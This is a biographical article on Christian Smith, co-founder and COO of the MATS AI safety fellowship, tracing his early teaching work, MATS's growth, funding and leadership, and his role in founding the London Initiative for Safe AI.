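# Christian Smith, co-founder and chief operating officer of the MATS AI safety program

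## Smith's studies and his early work in teaching and events

Christian Smith is the chief operating officer and a co-founder of MATS, a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity that runs a shared office for AI safety researchers. He is not the University of Notre Dame sociologist of the same name.

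MATS first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. ML is machine learning, and alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. For ten weeks, each participant, or fellow, works on a research project under a mentor, an established researcher who works at a university, at a company or independently. A research manager on MATS's staff helps them plan the project and make progress on it. The autumn 2026 cohort worked from 28 September to 4 December, and the fellows accepted for the extension phase then had further months of supported research. Applicants choose among seven tracks, which cover empirical and theoretical research, policy, forecasting, computer security, biosecurity and founding new organisations. They then apply to streams within a track, take tests and are interviewed. MATS does not require earlier experience in AI safety.

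MATS gives its main goal as growing the fields of AI safety and security. This work is usually called field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people who work on AI safety through training, mentorship, offices and funding, rather than doing the research oneself. Kuhan Jeyapragasan (2021) made part of the case for it in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, reminding student organisers that a career lasts about 80,000 hours and arguing that bringing one other person into a high-impact career probably takes far fewer. The argument holds only if that person would not have entered such a career anyway. Nobody can observe this directly, which is the main weakness in most claims about what field-building achieves.

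Jeyapragasan was writing for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find what helps others most and then do it. Stanford EA, the movement's student group at Stanford University, looks for problems that are large, neglected and possible to make progress on, because extra effort should do the most good there. Many early AI safety programs grew out of student groups like this one. MATS began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), whose programs Stanford EA's organisers largely ran.

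### Physics, teaching and operations

According to his biography on the MATS website, Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and did research at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He also worked at several organisations in operations, the practical side of running a place, such as its events, money, rooms and staff. He organised educational programs too, of which the biography names only the Uncommon Sense Seminar. An older version, MATS's *Christian Smith*, dates from his time as co-executive director and gives the same account of these years. Neither version gives dates or names the organisations where he worked in operations.

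Smith's profile on The Org, a website of organisation charts, lists a Bachelor of Science in the pedagogy of physics from Stanford in 2020. It also lists early research at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford runs for the US Department of Energy, and a job coordinating events and movement-building projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local effective altruism groups and conferences.

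All of this fits the MATS biography. A degree in teaching physics would explain why the biography mentions both particle physics and pedagogy, and the events job could be one of its unnamed operations posts. But The Org is the only source for the degree's exact name and year, the research at SLAC and the work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its profile is third-party and still lists Smith as co-executive director, a title he no longer holds.

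### The Uncommon Sense Seminar

In early 2021, high-school students could apply to Uncommon Sense, a free online program. Bit by Bit Coding, a nonprofit in Portland, Oregon, hosted it in partnership with Stanford EA. According to Idealist's *Bit by Bit Coding*, the nonprofit started with a summer camp that taught middle-school girls to code, opened school clubs the following year and added critical thinking in 2020.

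This is very probably the seminar in Smith's biography, but the only evidence is that the name, place and period match. The archived program page, Bit by Bit's *Uncommon Sense*, doesn't name the teachers but describes them as Stanford students with experience in computer science, economics, machine learning and public policy. Physics is not on that list, and if The Org has his graduation year right, Smith was no longer an undergraduate by early 2021.

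This may have a simple explanation. He may have stayed on at the university, or helped with an earlier run of the course. One of the advertised activities was to forecast when ten million Americans would have received a COVID-19 vaccine. The United States passed that mark in January 2021, so at least part of the course probably dates from 2020. Alternatively, he may have handled the organising and left the teaching to others. His biography uses the word "organized" and does not credit him with any particular lesson, so no part of the curriculum can safely be attributed to him.

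Stanford EA was growing fast at the time. By Jeyapragasan's account, it had effectively one organiser until 2019, and two years later it was among the largest groups in the movement. In December 2020, *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* reported that the group had about twice as much weekly programming and about twice as many active organisers as before the pandemic. Board members had also run a summer program on critical thinking and effective altruism for high-school students, which may have been a version of Uncommon Sense.

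Effective altruists disagreed about whether outreach to high schools was worthwhile. The organisers of several earlier attempts considered them failures. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, from September 2020, argued that people had read too much into those failures, since some of the evidence was not really relevant. It also argued that outreach to school students might rival outreach to undergraduates, and that the drawbacks of approaching younger people were real but not decisive.

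Bit by Bit presented Uncommon Sense as a course in reasoning and, in one draft of its description, promised to teach "not what to think, but how to think critically". The examples still favoured effective altruism. Prospective students read that a doctor typically saves only as many lives as a quantitative trader who gives away 1% of their income, a comparison that drew on 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation. The comparison is a fair exercise in estimation, but a sixteen-year-old might not have noticed that it is also a standard opening argument for effective altruism.

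In one half of the syllabus, "instrumental rationality", students worked out what they valued for its own sake and whether their plans and habits served it. The other half, "epistemic rationality", was about forming accurate beliefs from evidence, and covered statistics, cognitive biases, forecasting and models of complex systems. Bit by Bit said it had adapted some of the ideas from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, but was not affiliated with it.

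Classes met online for an hour every Wednesday afternoon, Pacific time. Each began with five minutes on a Fermi problem, which involves roughly estimating a figure nobody present knows. The classic example is how many piano tuners work in Chicago. One can estimate this by guessing the number of households, the share with a piano, how often a piano needs tuning and how many a tuner can manage in a year. Some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the answer is often within a factor of ten of the true number.

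The class then turned to the tool of the week, spending at least ten minutes on small-group discussion and about twenty on an activity. Topics included how to read a scientific study and the economics of choosing a career. Bit by Bit also invited students to play with cutting-edge AI and try to work out its effect on the world.

Several activities came from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a stag hunt, every player does best if they all hunt the stag, but anyone who doubts the others is safer catching a hare alone. A tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas gave students a harder problem. A player does better by betraying the other in any single round, but over many rounds players can punish betrayal and reward cooperation. The course also included a simulation of a Cold War nuclear crisis. Such a standoff partly resembles a stag hunt,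 since both sides are better off if neither launches and the danger comes from each side's fear that the other will. Bit by Bit's draft description used the same situation, with leaders deciding whether to launch, as an example of how hard it is to turn information into a good decision.

Students also competed against strangers in a challenge on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The challenge accompanied *The Economist*'s *World in 2021* issue. The questions included how many COVID-19 vaccines the US Food and Drug Administration would have approved or authorised by 31 March 2021 (the answer was three) and what China's year-on-year growth would be in the second quarter (7.9%). Entrants answer in probabilities, and the penalty grows with the square of the error, so someone who puts 90% on an event that doesn't happen is penalised more than twice as heavily as someone who puts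 60% on it.

#### The line-up puzzle

One of the sample puzzles for applicants was about a jury. A kidnapper has held a businessperson for ransom. The police are certain that the culprit is one of 30 people at a motel, all of whom fit the description and have weak alibis. The victim picks the accused out of a line-up. Witnesses correctly identify a guilty person about 60% of the time and wrongly pick any given innocent person about 10% of the time. How likely is it that the accused did it?

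Many people would say 60%, or something higher. The right method is Bayes' rule, which starts from how likely guilt was before the evidence and then adjusts for how much better guilt explains the evidence than innocence does. Before the line-up, one suspect in 30 is guilty, so the odds against the accused are 1 to 29. A witness is six times as likely to pick a guilty person as an innocent one (60% divided by 10%). Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 29, and as a probability:

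(0.6 × 1/30) ÷ (0.6 × 1/30 + 0.1 × 29/30) = 6/35, or about 17%.

It may be easier to picture 300 such cases, each with one of the 30 suspects chosen at random to stand trial. Witnesses pick six of the ten guilty defendants and 29 of the 290 innocent ones, so six of the 35 people identified are guilty. The accused is still probably innocent, though the line-up has raised the chance of guilt from about 3% to 17%.

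Even if witnesses never missed a culprit, the probability would reach only 26% if they still picked one innocent person in ten. Cutting false identifications to 1%, while witnesses still identified 60% of culprits, would bring it to 67%. A second witness with the same record who picked the same person would raise the original 17% to 55%, if the two made their mistakes independently. The second identification would add much less if the witnesses had talked to each other or seen the same misleading photograph. The calculation also assumes that the police had no particular reason to put this suspect in the line-up. If they did, the starting odds were better than 1 to 29.

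In another puzzle, an economics professor has $20 in cash, needs more for an expensive lunch, and must get it from the students without lying to them. The usual solution is to auction the $20 bill, with the two highest bidders both paying and only the winner collecting. A student who has bid $19 against a rival's $20 loses $19 by stopping, but only $1 by winning at $21. The rival then faces the same choice, and the total climbs well past $20 even though each bid looks sensible.

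The last sample question was why a selfish person might vote, given that one vote almost never decides an election. Bit by Bit's hint pointed to timeless decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if deciding the outcome of reasoning that others share. If many people think alike, each in effect decides for all of them. That answer is much more contestable than the one about the line-up. Critics of such theories reply that one voter's choice does not cause anyone else's, however similar their reasoning.

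#### Size, results and closure

Bit by Bit turned applicants away to keep the number of students per teacher low. Stanford EA had found that small groups worked better in its own introductory course. Jeyapragasan first ran that course as a single weekly discussion for 15 to 20 people, and only one became more involved afterwards. When the course had two to five participants per organiser, five to ten people regularly asked to do more, and one to three each quarter became highly engaged organisers. Stanford EA was also growing at the time, so the smaller classes may not explain all of the increase.

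It is unknown whether Uncommon Sense improved anyone's reasoning. Bit by Bit reported encouraging preliminary data but acknowledged that the sample was small and that a randomised trial had not been possible. The course's students had volunteered for an extra hour of statistics and philosophy every week, so their results are a poor guide to how it would affect other people.

Bit by Bit has since posted a notice that the seminar will not run again, and in January 2025 the repository holding the website's code became a read-only archive. By then Smith had moved from working with school students to working with aspiring researchers at MATS, which he joined in June 2022, according to The Org.

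## How MATS began and when Smith joined

MATS had already run once when Smith arrived. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started a pilot in late October 2021 under the name SERI MATS. Both had run SERI projects, such as hackathons and summer research programs, according to ARM Fund, which helped pay for their next round. The pilot had one mentor, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher best known as lead author of a 2019 paper on how a trained model could come to pursue its own goals.

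Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop announced the pilot on 5 December 2021, in a post that Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* partly reproduces. They wanted more people to work on "alignment theory", by which they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. In the long term, they aimed to help people move from an AI safety reading group to a job in the field.

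Zhang and Warlop asked the teachers of an online course, Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals, to recommend promising students. They interviewed these students, chose some, and paid them to work through Hubinger's reading list for ten hours a week over six weeks. Each participant then wrote a "distillation", a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger used the distillations to decide who would go on to two months of original research on a problem from his list.

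One participant was Ryan Kidd, then finishing a physics PhD in Australia. He told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals". The notes to another interview with him, BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, describe MATS as growing from 15 scholars. Both numbers could be right, because the organisers expected 10 to 15 distillations, one from each participant. Perhaps as many as 15 people did the reading and five went on to the research.

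Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supported the pilot with three grants totalling $195,000. It gave the money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles finances and administration for university research groups.

### The plan for summer 2022

Kidd visited Berkeley during the pilot and advised the organisers on how to run the program. They invited him to help with the next round, and he took charge of choosing its mentors. On 27 April 2022, Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (as "Oliver Z") invited applications in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*.

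There were six mentors, including Hubinger. From 6 June, participants would spend four weeks reading online for about ten hours a week, then two weeks in July on a trial project with a mentor. "Assuming all goes well", they would go to Berkeley for eight weeks of full research, ending on 16 September. They would receive $6,000 for the online stages and $16,000 at the end, on top of housing, office space and other expenses.

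Alignment researchers had not settled on basic methods, and nobody knew which approach would work. The organisers therefore wanted to support many research agendas that would not all fail for the same reason. They thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource. Each mentor set the questions for their own applicants and could leave the program at any time, and the organisers preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. They also believed that many capable people were kept out of the field because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, lacked financial stability or could not take risks.

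One reader of *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* objected that the trial project would put off these cautious people, because a student who gave up another summer job might be out of the program by mid-July. The reader suggested two or three shorter projects with different mentors, or a guaranteed alternative, such as paid work on distillations, for anyone who didn't find a match. The objection is fair, because the organisers had listed low risk tolerance as a barrier they hoped to remove, and the trial project added a risk.

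The $6,000 would have made this easier to bear. The reader also accepted that the plan would be fine if more than 90% of participants got through, few of them would suit more than one project, and two-week trials were much more valuable than one-week trials, but doubted the last two conditions.

### Smith's arrival

Smith did not sign the April announcement. *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the winter cohort on 8 October. He could have worked there before he signed anything, but the best estimate of his start is June 2022, the date listed by The Org. The Org's *Ryan Kidd* lists April 2022 as Kidd's start, which fits the April announcement and lends some support to the date for Smith. Kidd's recollection that Smith joined "shortly thereafter", around the time the original organisers were leaving, also fits a June start.

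If Smith did join in June, he arrived at about the time the online reading began. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang had already published the schedule and named most of the mentors, so they probably designed the summer program. They still had to arrange housing, workspace and food for a cohort in Berkeley. Smith may have done some of that work in 2022, but this is a guess based on his background in operations.

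Zhang left to found the Center for AI Safety with the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. The center is a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, and The Org's *Center for AI Safety* lists Zhang as a co-founder. Kidd remembers that Warlop stayed "to help run one program". Warlop also signed the October announcement, so he at least helped plan the winter round.

The summer cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's page on former fellow Dane Sherburn. The mentors came from organisations including OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fellows spent five weeks online, one fewer than planned, and eight in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,008,127 for this cohort, about five times what it had given for the pilot.

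### The winter 2022 cohort

The October announcement is the earliest known MATS document with Smith's name on it. It is weak evidence of his own views, because it repeats much of the April text and two other people also signed it.

The organisers now named 17 mentors. Hubinger, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong returned from the April list, and the new names included Neel Nanda, Owain Evans and Hendrycks. Each research agenda had its own stream and selection questions, some of which were hard. Kidd, Warlop and Smith advised applicants that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Applicants could also propose their own agenda, but the organisers expected to be more selective about these proposals.

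Training would run online for six weeks from 7 November, at 10 to 20 hours a week. Selected fellows would then work full-time in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023, and some would continue for two more months in Berkeley or London. The main timetable no longer included the two-week trial project, although the answers to applicants' questions still mentioned a "research sprint". Only some of those who did the training would go to Berkeley, so the risk that the April reader had complained about remained.

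Mentors would meet fellows for one or two hours a week, or 8 to 16 hours over eight weeks, while a fellow would work about 320 hours. To help fellows between these meetings, MATS had "Technical Generalist" staff who acted as teaching assistants. The organisers also planned two or three seminars or workshops a week. Mentors would choose the first research direction, but by default fellows would later develop their own.

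The seminars also mattered for immigration. The organisers said foreign fellows could come on US B-1 business visitor visas because MATS was "a scientific and educational seminar and independent research program". Citizens of some countries could use the faster visa waiver, but only for 90 days. The Berkeley phase lasted 53 days, so a two-month extension there would have exceeded the limit, which may have been one attraction of London.

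SERI and BERI ran the winter program together. They had support from Lightcone Infrastructure, which builds offices and websites for people working on AI safety, and from Conjecture, an AI company in London. SERI could not pay fellows itself. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that grew out of effective altruism, offered the same stipends as in the summer: $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the research phase.

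Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 to BERI and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, another charity, for the program's third cohort. Together these grants were about three and a half times the summer's funding. Open Philanthropy also gave Conjecture $457,380 for office space and operations in London, to extend a cohort that had begun in Berkeley.

The organisers suggested that fellows might later apply for grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, four days after the training was due to start. Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took FTX money, so the collapse removed a possible source of funding for its graduates but not MATS's own funding.

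### Separation from SERI

MATS left SERI in 2023. Open Philanthropy still described it as SERI's program when it gave BERI $428,942 for the fourth cohort, which ran that summer. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), including Smith and Kidd, called the program "formerly SERI MATS" in their report on the cohort. By November, Good Ventures described a $2,641,368 award for MATS as support for BERI's work with AI Safety Support and did not mention SERI (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2023).

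MATS still relied on BERI as its fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and accounts for money for a project. That arrangement ended around the end of 2023. MATS's *Financial Transparency* dates its independent finances from 2024 but includes a tax notice for 2023, so the new corporation, MATS Research Inc., probably existed by the end of that year.

MATS Research's first listed gift was $1,000 from BERI on 29 January 2024. BERI sent $499,000 four days later, which suggests the first payment was a test of the new account. Two more payments brought BERI's total for the year to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy then began funding MATS Research directly, with two grants totalling $3,382,029.

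### Smith's title of co-founder

MATS now calls both Kidd and Smith co-founders. Its earlier biographies, *Ryan Kidd* and *Christian Smith*, called them co-executive directors of MATS and co-founders of LISA, but not co-founders of MATS.

By Kidd's account, Zhang and Warlop founded the program, Kidd entered it as a participant and Smith came later. Kidd told Haimes that Warlop had stayed on for a time and that Zhang, "the other co-founder", had left. He described Smith as his co-director. MATS counts the pilot, in winter 2021–22, as its first program in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*.

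The two accounts are compatible if "co-founder" refers to MATS Research, the organisation that took over the program. Kidd says that he and Smith had been running MATS together since Smith joined, so they would have been in charge when it became independent. That would make them founders of the organisation, even though other people had started the program.

The names of the first officers would help settle the matter. MATS posts its articles of incorporation, bylaws and application for tax exemption, but its transparency page does not itself name any officers. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile for grantmakers with figures from 2024, lists three board members: Joshua Jacobson, Michael Aird and Abigail Olvera. Kidd and Smith are not on that list, but this is little evidence either way, since charity founders often work as staff under a separate board.

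It is safer to call Smith a co-founder of MATS Research and an early organiser of the program it inherited than a co-founder of the program itself. One could also defend the latter title by dating the program's founding to summer 2022, when MATS ran what it calls its first full-scale program. Smith probably joined near the beginning of that summer's program, but Zhang and Warlop helped to plan it before he arrived, so they would have at least as good a claim.

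## Running MATS with Ryan Kidd

Kidd has described his part in running MATS in several interviews, but Smith is not known to have described his own duties. The evidence about Smith's duties comes mainly from a remark by Kidd, the acknowledgements of a MATS report and a tax return.

At first Kidd chose the mentors himself. For summer 2022 he picked people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Lightcone offices in Berkeley, where he worked. He told Haimes that this later seemed "a very arbitrary way" to steer a young field, especially once MATS had funding for 60 fellows instead of 30. He built a more formal process in which senior researchers advise on who should be a mentor. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager who also hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, took over the process, improved it and ran it for about a year and a half. By February 2026 Filan had left for another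 job, and Juan Gil was taking charge.

For summer 2026, 275 people applied to be mentors, and about 30 advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted the top 10% and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. Its staff chose among the rest, using past ratings for returning mentors and looking for new mentors whose research would broaden the program. Kidd said that MATS turned down about 80% of applicants, which leaves about 55 mentors. He also said that about half of those accepted came from the middle group, which means an applicant in that group had about a one in five chance.

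MATS relies on advisers to judge mentors and on mentors to judge fellows, a system Kidd calls a "chain of trust". This makes sense if the advisers know more about research than MATS's staff, but a mistake the advisers share will affect every later choice. MATS reserves some places for less popular research agendas, which reduces that risk.

Kidd said MATS had outlived most of the field-building projects that started around 2022 partly because he and Smith both insisted on doing things "the right way". He said some other projects disliked restrictions, but he and Smith wanted a human resources department and a community health policy, meaning rules and support to keep fellows and mentors safe and well. This is the most specific public account of Smith's influence on MATS.

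Kidd thought a second reason was probably more important. He had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy decided what to fund, and then built MATS's mentor selection around the experts it would have consulted. He described this as his own project and didn't mention Smith. Neither explanation is easy to check, because nobody has systematically compared MATS with the projects that closed.

According to Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' filings, MATS's 2024 tax return lists Smith as both the principal officer and the person who kept the books. The form has space for only one principal officer, and Kidd had the same title and the same 40-hour week, so the entry does not show that Smith outranked him. Keeping the books is a more specific responsibility, but Smith may not have done the accounts himself, since MATS spent $34,770 on outside accounting that year.

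### The winter 2023–24 cohort

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues described the program's fifth cohort in detail in a retrospective. Smith is one of the eight listed authors, but his part was limited. According to the acknowledgements, he was one of six people who edited particular sections, while Rocket Drew was the primary contributor and Kidd managed and edited the project.

There were 63 fellows, five of them entirely remote, chosen from 429 applicants. The retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in its summary but names 23 in its full list, and doesn't explain the difference. The main research phase ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024.

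#### Choosing and paying fellows

MATS could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted. A group called the MATS Executive divided the places among mentors according to how valuable one more fellow would be to each. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any. Rocket and colleagues don't say who belonged to the Executive, so Smith's role in these decisions is unclear.

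To make the money go further, MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour. MATS had asked former fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come without a stipend. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the survey missed people who had stayed away because the old stipend was too low, and that former fellows already knew how useful the program had been to them. They estimated that the cut paid for about 18 more places.

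Mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of trained models to explain their behaviour (mechanistic interpretability), had the longest selection process. He trained 30 people online for a month, ending with a two-week research project in pairs, and ten of them went on to Berkeley.

#### Support during the program

Fellows lived and worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn that Lightcone Infrastructure runs. The median fellow spent two hours a week in contact with their mentor. Research managers provided much of the other help.

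This was a new role. MATS had previously offered optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers, and the coaches seldom met the mentors. In autumn 2023 a MATS coordinator in London tried a different approach with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Each week the coordinator asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then wrote Perez a summary. Perez said these notes provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the model for most of the winter cohort.

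The research managers also helped with a problem in the program's design. Fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from their mentors, whose opinions affect whether a fellow can continue. Fellows can more easily admit to a research manager that a project has stalled. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after the research manager passed on what the fellows had said.

MATS also had a community manager, who helped fellows with conflicts, stress and burnout. Where appropriate, MATS kept this support separate from evaluation, so that fellows could ask for help without harming their prospects. 67% of fellows met the community manager just once, and the median fellow gained no productive hours. A few benefited a lot, and fellows reported gaining 170 hours in total. Some who never asked for help said they were glad it was available. Kidd said he and Smith had insisted on this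 kind of support, although Rocket and colleagues do not connect the community manager's role with either man.

#### Results

MATS evaluated the program mostly through surveys. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, fellows answered 9.2 out of 10 on average, and mentors 8.2. The fellows' "net promoter score", the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or less, was +74.

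Halfway through, mentors judged what 56 of the fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 77% could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company and 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation. These were predictions by mentors who had chosen the fellows themselves.

Fellows also rated their own skills before and after, and their average ratings rose by 1.25 to 1.93 points out of ten in each of four areas, including technical skill and research judgement. There was no comparison group, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway. When asked what they would have done without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said alignment research with one.

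The figures for research management show how rough such estimates can be. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more because of it, but gaining only ten productive hours over the ten weeks, which is a 2.5% increase for someone working 40 hours a week. Both answers could be right if research managers mainly helped fellows choose better work, but some fellows may have guessed badly. The median fellow valued the meetings at $1,000, and the median mentor valued them at $3,000. Rocket and colleagues didn't report what the service cost, so these figures can't show whether it was worth the money.

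Grant decisions are better evidence, because people outside MATS made them. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who asked it to pay for an extension. These decisions weren't completely independent of the program, because one of the fund's grantmakers had held a workshop for fellows on how the fund made decisions. MATS itself accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension phase, and 56% of them worked from LISA's office in London.

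#### Faults and planned changes

Rocket and colleagues thought the cohort had done too much mechanistic interpretability, which featured in 37% of the fellows' final talks. They estimated that the whole AI safety field had only about 500 technical researchers, so a program with about 60 fellows could change its balance. They planned to support more work on testing models for dangerous abilities and on keeping untrusted models under control, and to add mentors in AI governance, which MATS had mostly neglected.

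The weekly discussions of AI safety strategy were another disappointment. The median fellow went to four of the seven, and more than half of fellows wanted fewer. Some found them too basic, and others struggled to fit them in as research deadlines approached. MATS decided to make future discussions opt-in instead of opt-out, and planned to hold more of them early in the program.

MATS also had practical failures. It had bought enough programming tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, and one mentor complained of mixed messages about whether coding interviews were available. Another had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area because there weren't enough meeting rooms. Of the mentors who had research managers, 40% suggested that theirs could have more research experience. MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers and to look for that experience in candidates.

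The authors also promised an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors. Kidd's second explanation for MATS's survival, which he gave to Haimes, was that he had modelled MATS on its funder's decisions "from the very beginning". This is harder to accept in full because the board was still only a plan in 2024. But MATS was already asking trusted experts about candidates, and he may have meant that.

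### Growth since 2024

By winter 2023–24, MATS had doubled in size since summer 2022, when it had 31 fellows. It had grown more than twelvefold since the pilot, which Kidd remembers as having five people, but the comparison with summer 2022 is fairer because the pilot had a single mentor and was much less formal.

Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said in the January 2026 episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS had 446 alumni. If the third and fourth cohorts had about 60 fellows each, the first five had 220 to 230 in total. That leaves about 220 for the three cohorts that probably followed by the end of summer 2025, or a little over 70 each. This estimate is rough, and later cohorts were probably larger, since about 55 mentors were chosen for summer 2026.

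The extension phase lasted about three and a half months in 2024, but by August 2026 MATS was offering 6 to 12 months of funded research. MATS advertised a 12-week main program at that time, although the autumn dates cover only ten weeks. The length may vary by season, since the summer program ran from June to August.

MATS reported on its 2024 tax return that it had employed 27 people during the year. By 24 November 2026 its team page listed about 70 staff, nearly 30 of them research managers. Part of the increase came from London, where MATS now has more than a dozen people, compared with two employees in all of Europe in 2024. It also has a British subsidiary and holds a separate symposium in London. Kidd said in February 2026 that Washington, DC had become a third location. In August MATS still mentioned only its Berkeley and London offices, so fellows in Washington may have been working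 from someone else's office.

Funding has grown faster, with the cash gifts MATS lists totaling $6.25 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. MATS's tax return shows about $60,000 more revenue for 2024 than the list. It also shows $60,000 still owed to MATS at the end of the year, which probably explains the difference.

MATS spent $2.9 million in 2024, less than half its revenue. But donors had restricted most of what was left, and MATS could spend only $438,643 as it chose. The spending figure may not include the program's stipends. MATS reported no grants to individuals, which suggests that another organisation was still paying them.

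About 96% of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that has long provided most of Coefficient's funds. AI companies also gave credits and access to their models, including $120,000 worth from OpenAI in March 2026, but these were small by comparison.

Haimes was uneasy about a program that chose mentors with its main funder, Coefficient Giving, in mind. Kidd replied that the funder's staff had discussed research topics with MATS more in the early days, but that MATS had made its own choices for at least two and a half years. He also said that other funders were more selective about the research they would support through MATS. His reply answers the worry that Coefficient Giving picks the mentors, but MATS and its funder could still make the same mistakes, since Kidd deliberately recruited the kind of experts the funder would consult.

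### Smith's titles and MATS's present structure

The 2024 tax return lists Smith and Kidd as co-executive directors. The Org still gave Smith that title in September 2025, as did MATS on 22 February 2026, and the MATS website listed Kidd as co-executive director on 4 March. By 24 November, Kidd was chief executive and president and Smith was chief operating officer, so their titles probably changed between March and November 2026. MATS's team page doesn't give an exact date or a reason.

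Joshua Jacobson, a board member, had previously held the title of president. In 2024 only he, Aird and Olvera had votes on the board. Aird and Olvera still appear on the team page, now alongside Connor Campbell and Buck Shlegeris.

Jim Chapman currently leads the operations team, which looks after the systems, offices and daily needs of staff and fellows. Laura Vaughan leads the research team. Gil's program team selects mentors and fellows and studies the program's impact. Other people lead community support, human resources, computing and security. The scientific director and the head of growth are both interim, so the structure may change again.

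MATS does not say which of these teams report to Smith. Chief operating officers often oversee operations, finance and human resources, but the job varies widely between organisations. Chapman's post shows at least that Smith does not lead the operations team directly.

### Smith's public statements

Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* lists eight podcasts, talks and panels between September 2023 and February 2026. Smith has no comparable list, and no interview, talk or article by him alone has turned up, though his name is so common that some may have been missed. His known public writing on MATS was all signed with colleagues, including the October 2022 announcement and the retrospectives, and doesn't show where he disagreed with them. Kidd's opinions on when human-level AI will arrive, or on which skills the field lacks, are not evidence of Smith's.

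## Founding the London Initiative for Safe AI

The second organisation Smith helped to found, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), opened a shared office for AI safety researchers in September 2023. James Fox, Mike Brozowski and colleagues announced it publicly a few months later. They listed its team as Fox, Brozowski, Joe Murray, Nina Wolff-Ingham, Kidd and Smith, and named five advisers. They wrote that all eleven had helped with the announcement and "contributed significantly" to the founding, but did not specify what each person did.

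The Org dates LISA to March 2023, six months before the office opened, but Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of the company's official filings, shows that it was incorporated on 19 June 2023. The March date may refer to an earlier, informal arrangement. Callum McDougall runs ARENA, a course in the programming and machine learning skills needed for alignment research. He recalled in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that ARENA's second run had shared offices with MATS fellows from the third cohort's extension phase. That cohort's main program ended in February 2023, so the two groups probably began sharing offices before LISA had its own.

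### Why MATS needed a London base

Most MATS fellows spent the main program in Berkeley, but the 90-day limit on the US visa waiver made it hard for some to stay for the extension phase. Fox and colleagues cited Britain's more favourable immigration rules as a reason to bring MATS cohorts to London. They also thought London had many capable researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family.

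London was also attractive because Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had offices there, and the British government had recently hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute. Researchers could travel to meet officials in half an hour or less.

The fourth cohort's extension followed its summer 2023 program, at about the time LISA opened. Henry Sleight, one of LISA's advisers, wrote that the extension "would not have been possible without LISA", which housed both the fellows and the only MATS staff member in London. One fellow took a job with another organisation in the office, and several began projects with people there they had not worked closely with before. Sleight may have overstated LISA's importance, since MATS could presumably have rented desks elsewhere, though a single employee would have struggled to find and run an office as well as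 look after the fellows. MATS's first trial of research management, with Ethan Perez's fellows, took place in London that autumn, so it was probably at LISA too.

LISA was also the most popular workplace for the next extension, in spring 2024. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 45% of the 36 fellows (about 16) worked there, 11% worked at FAR Labs in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely. Rocket and colleagues had put LISA's share at 56%, or about 20 people. That equals the combined share for both offices, so they may have included FAR Labs by mistake, or some fellows may have changed their plans. The lower figure is the better estimate because the retrospective is specifically about that phase and gives the full breakdown.

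### How a shared office is supposed to help

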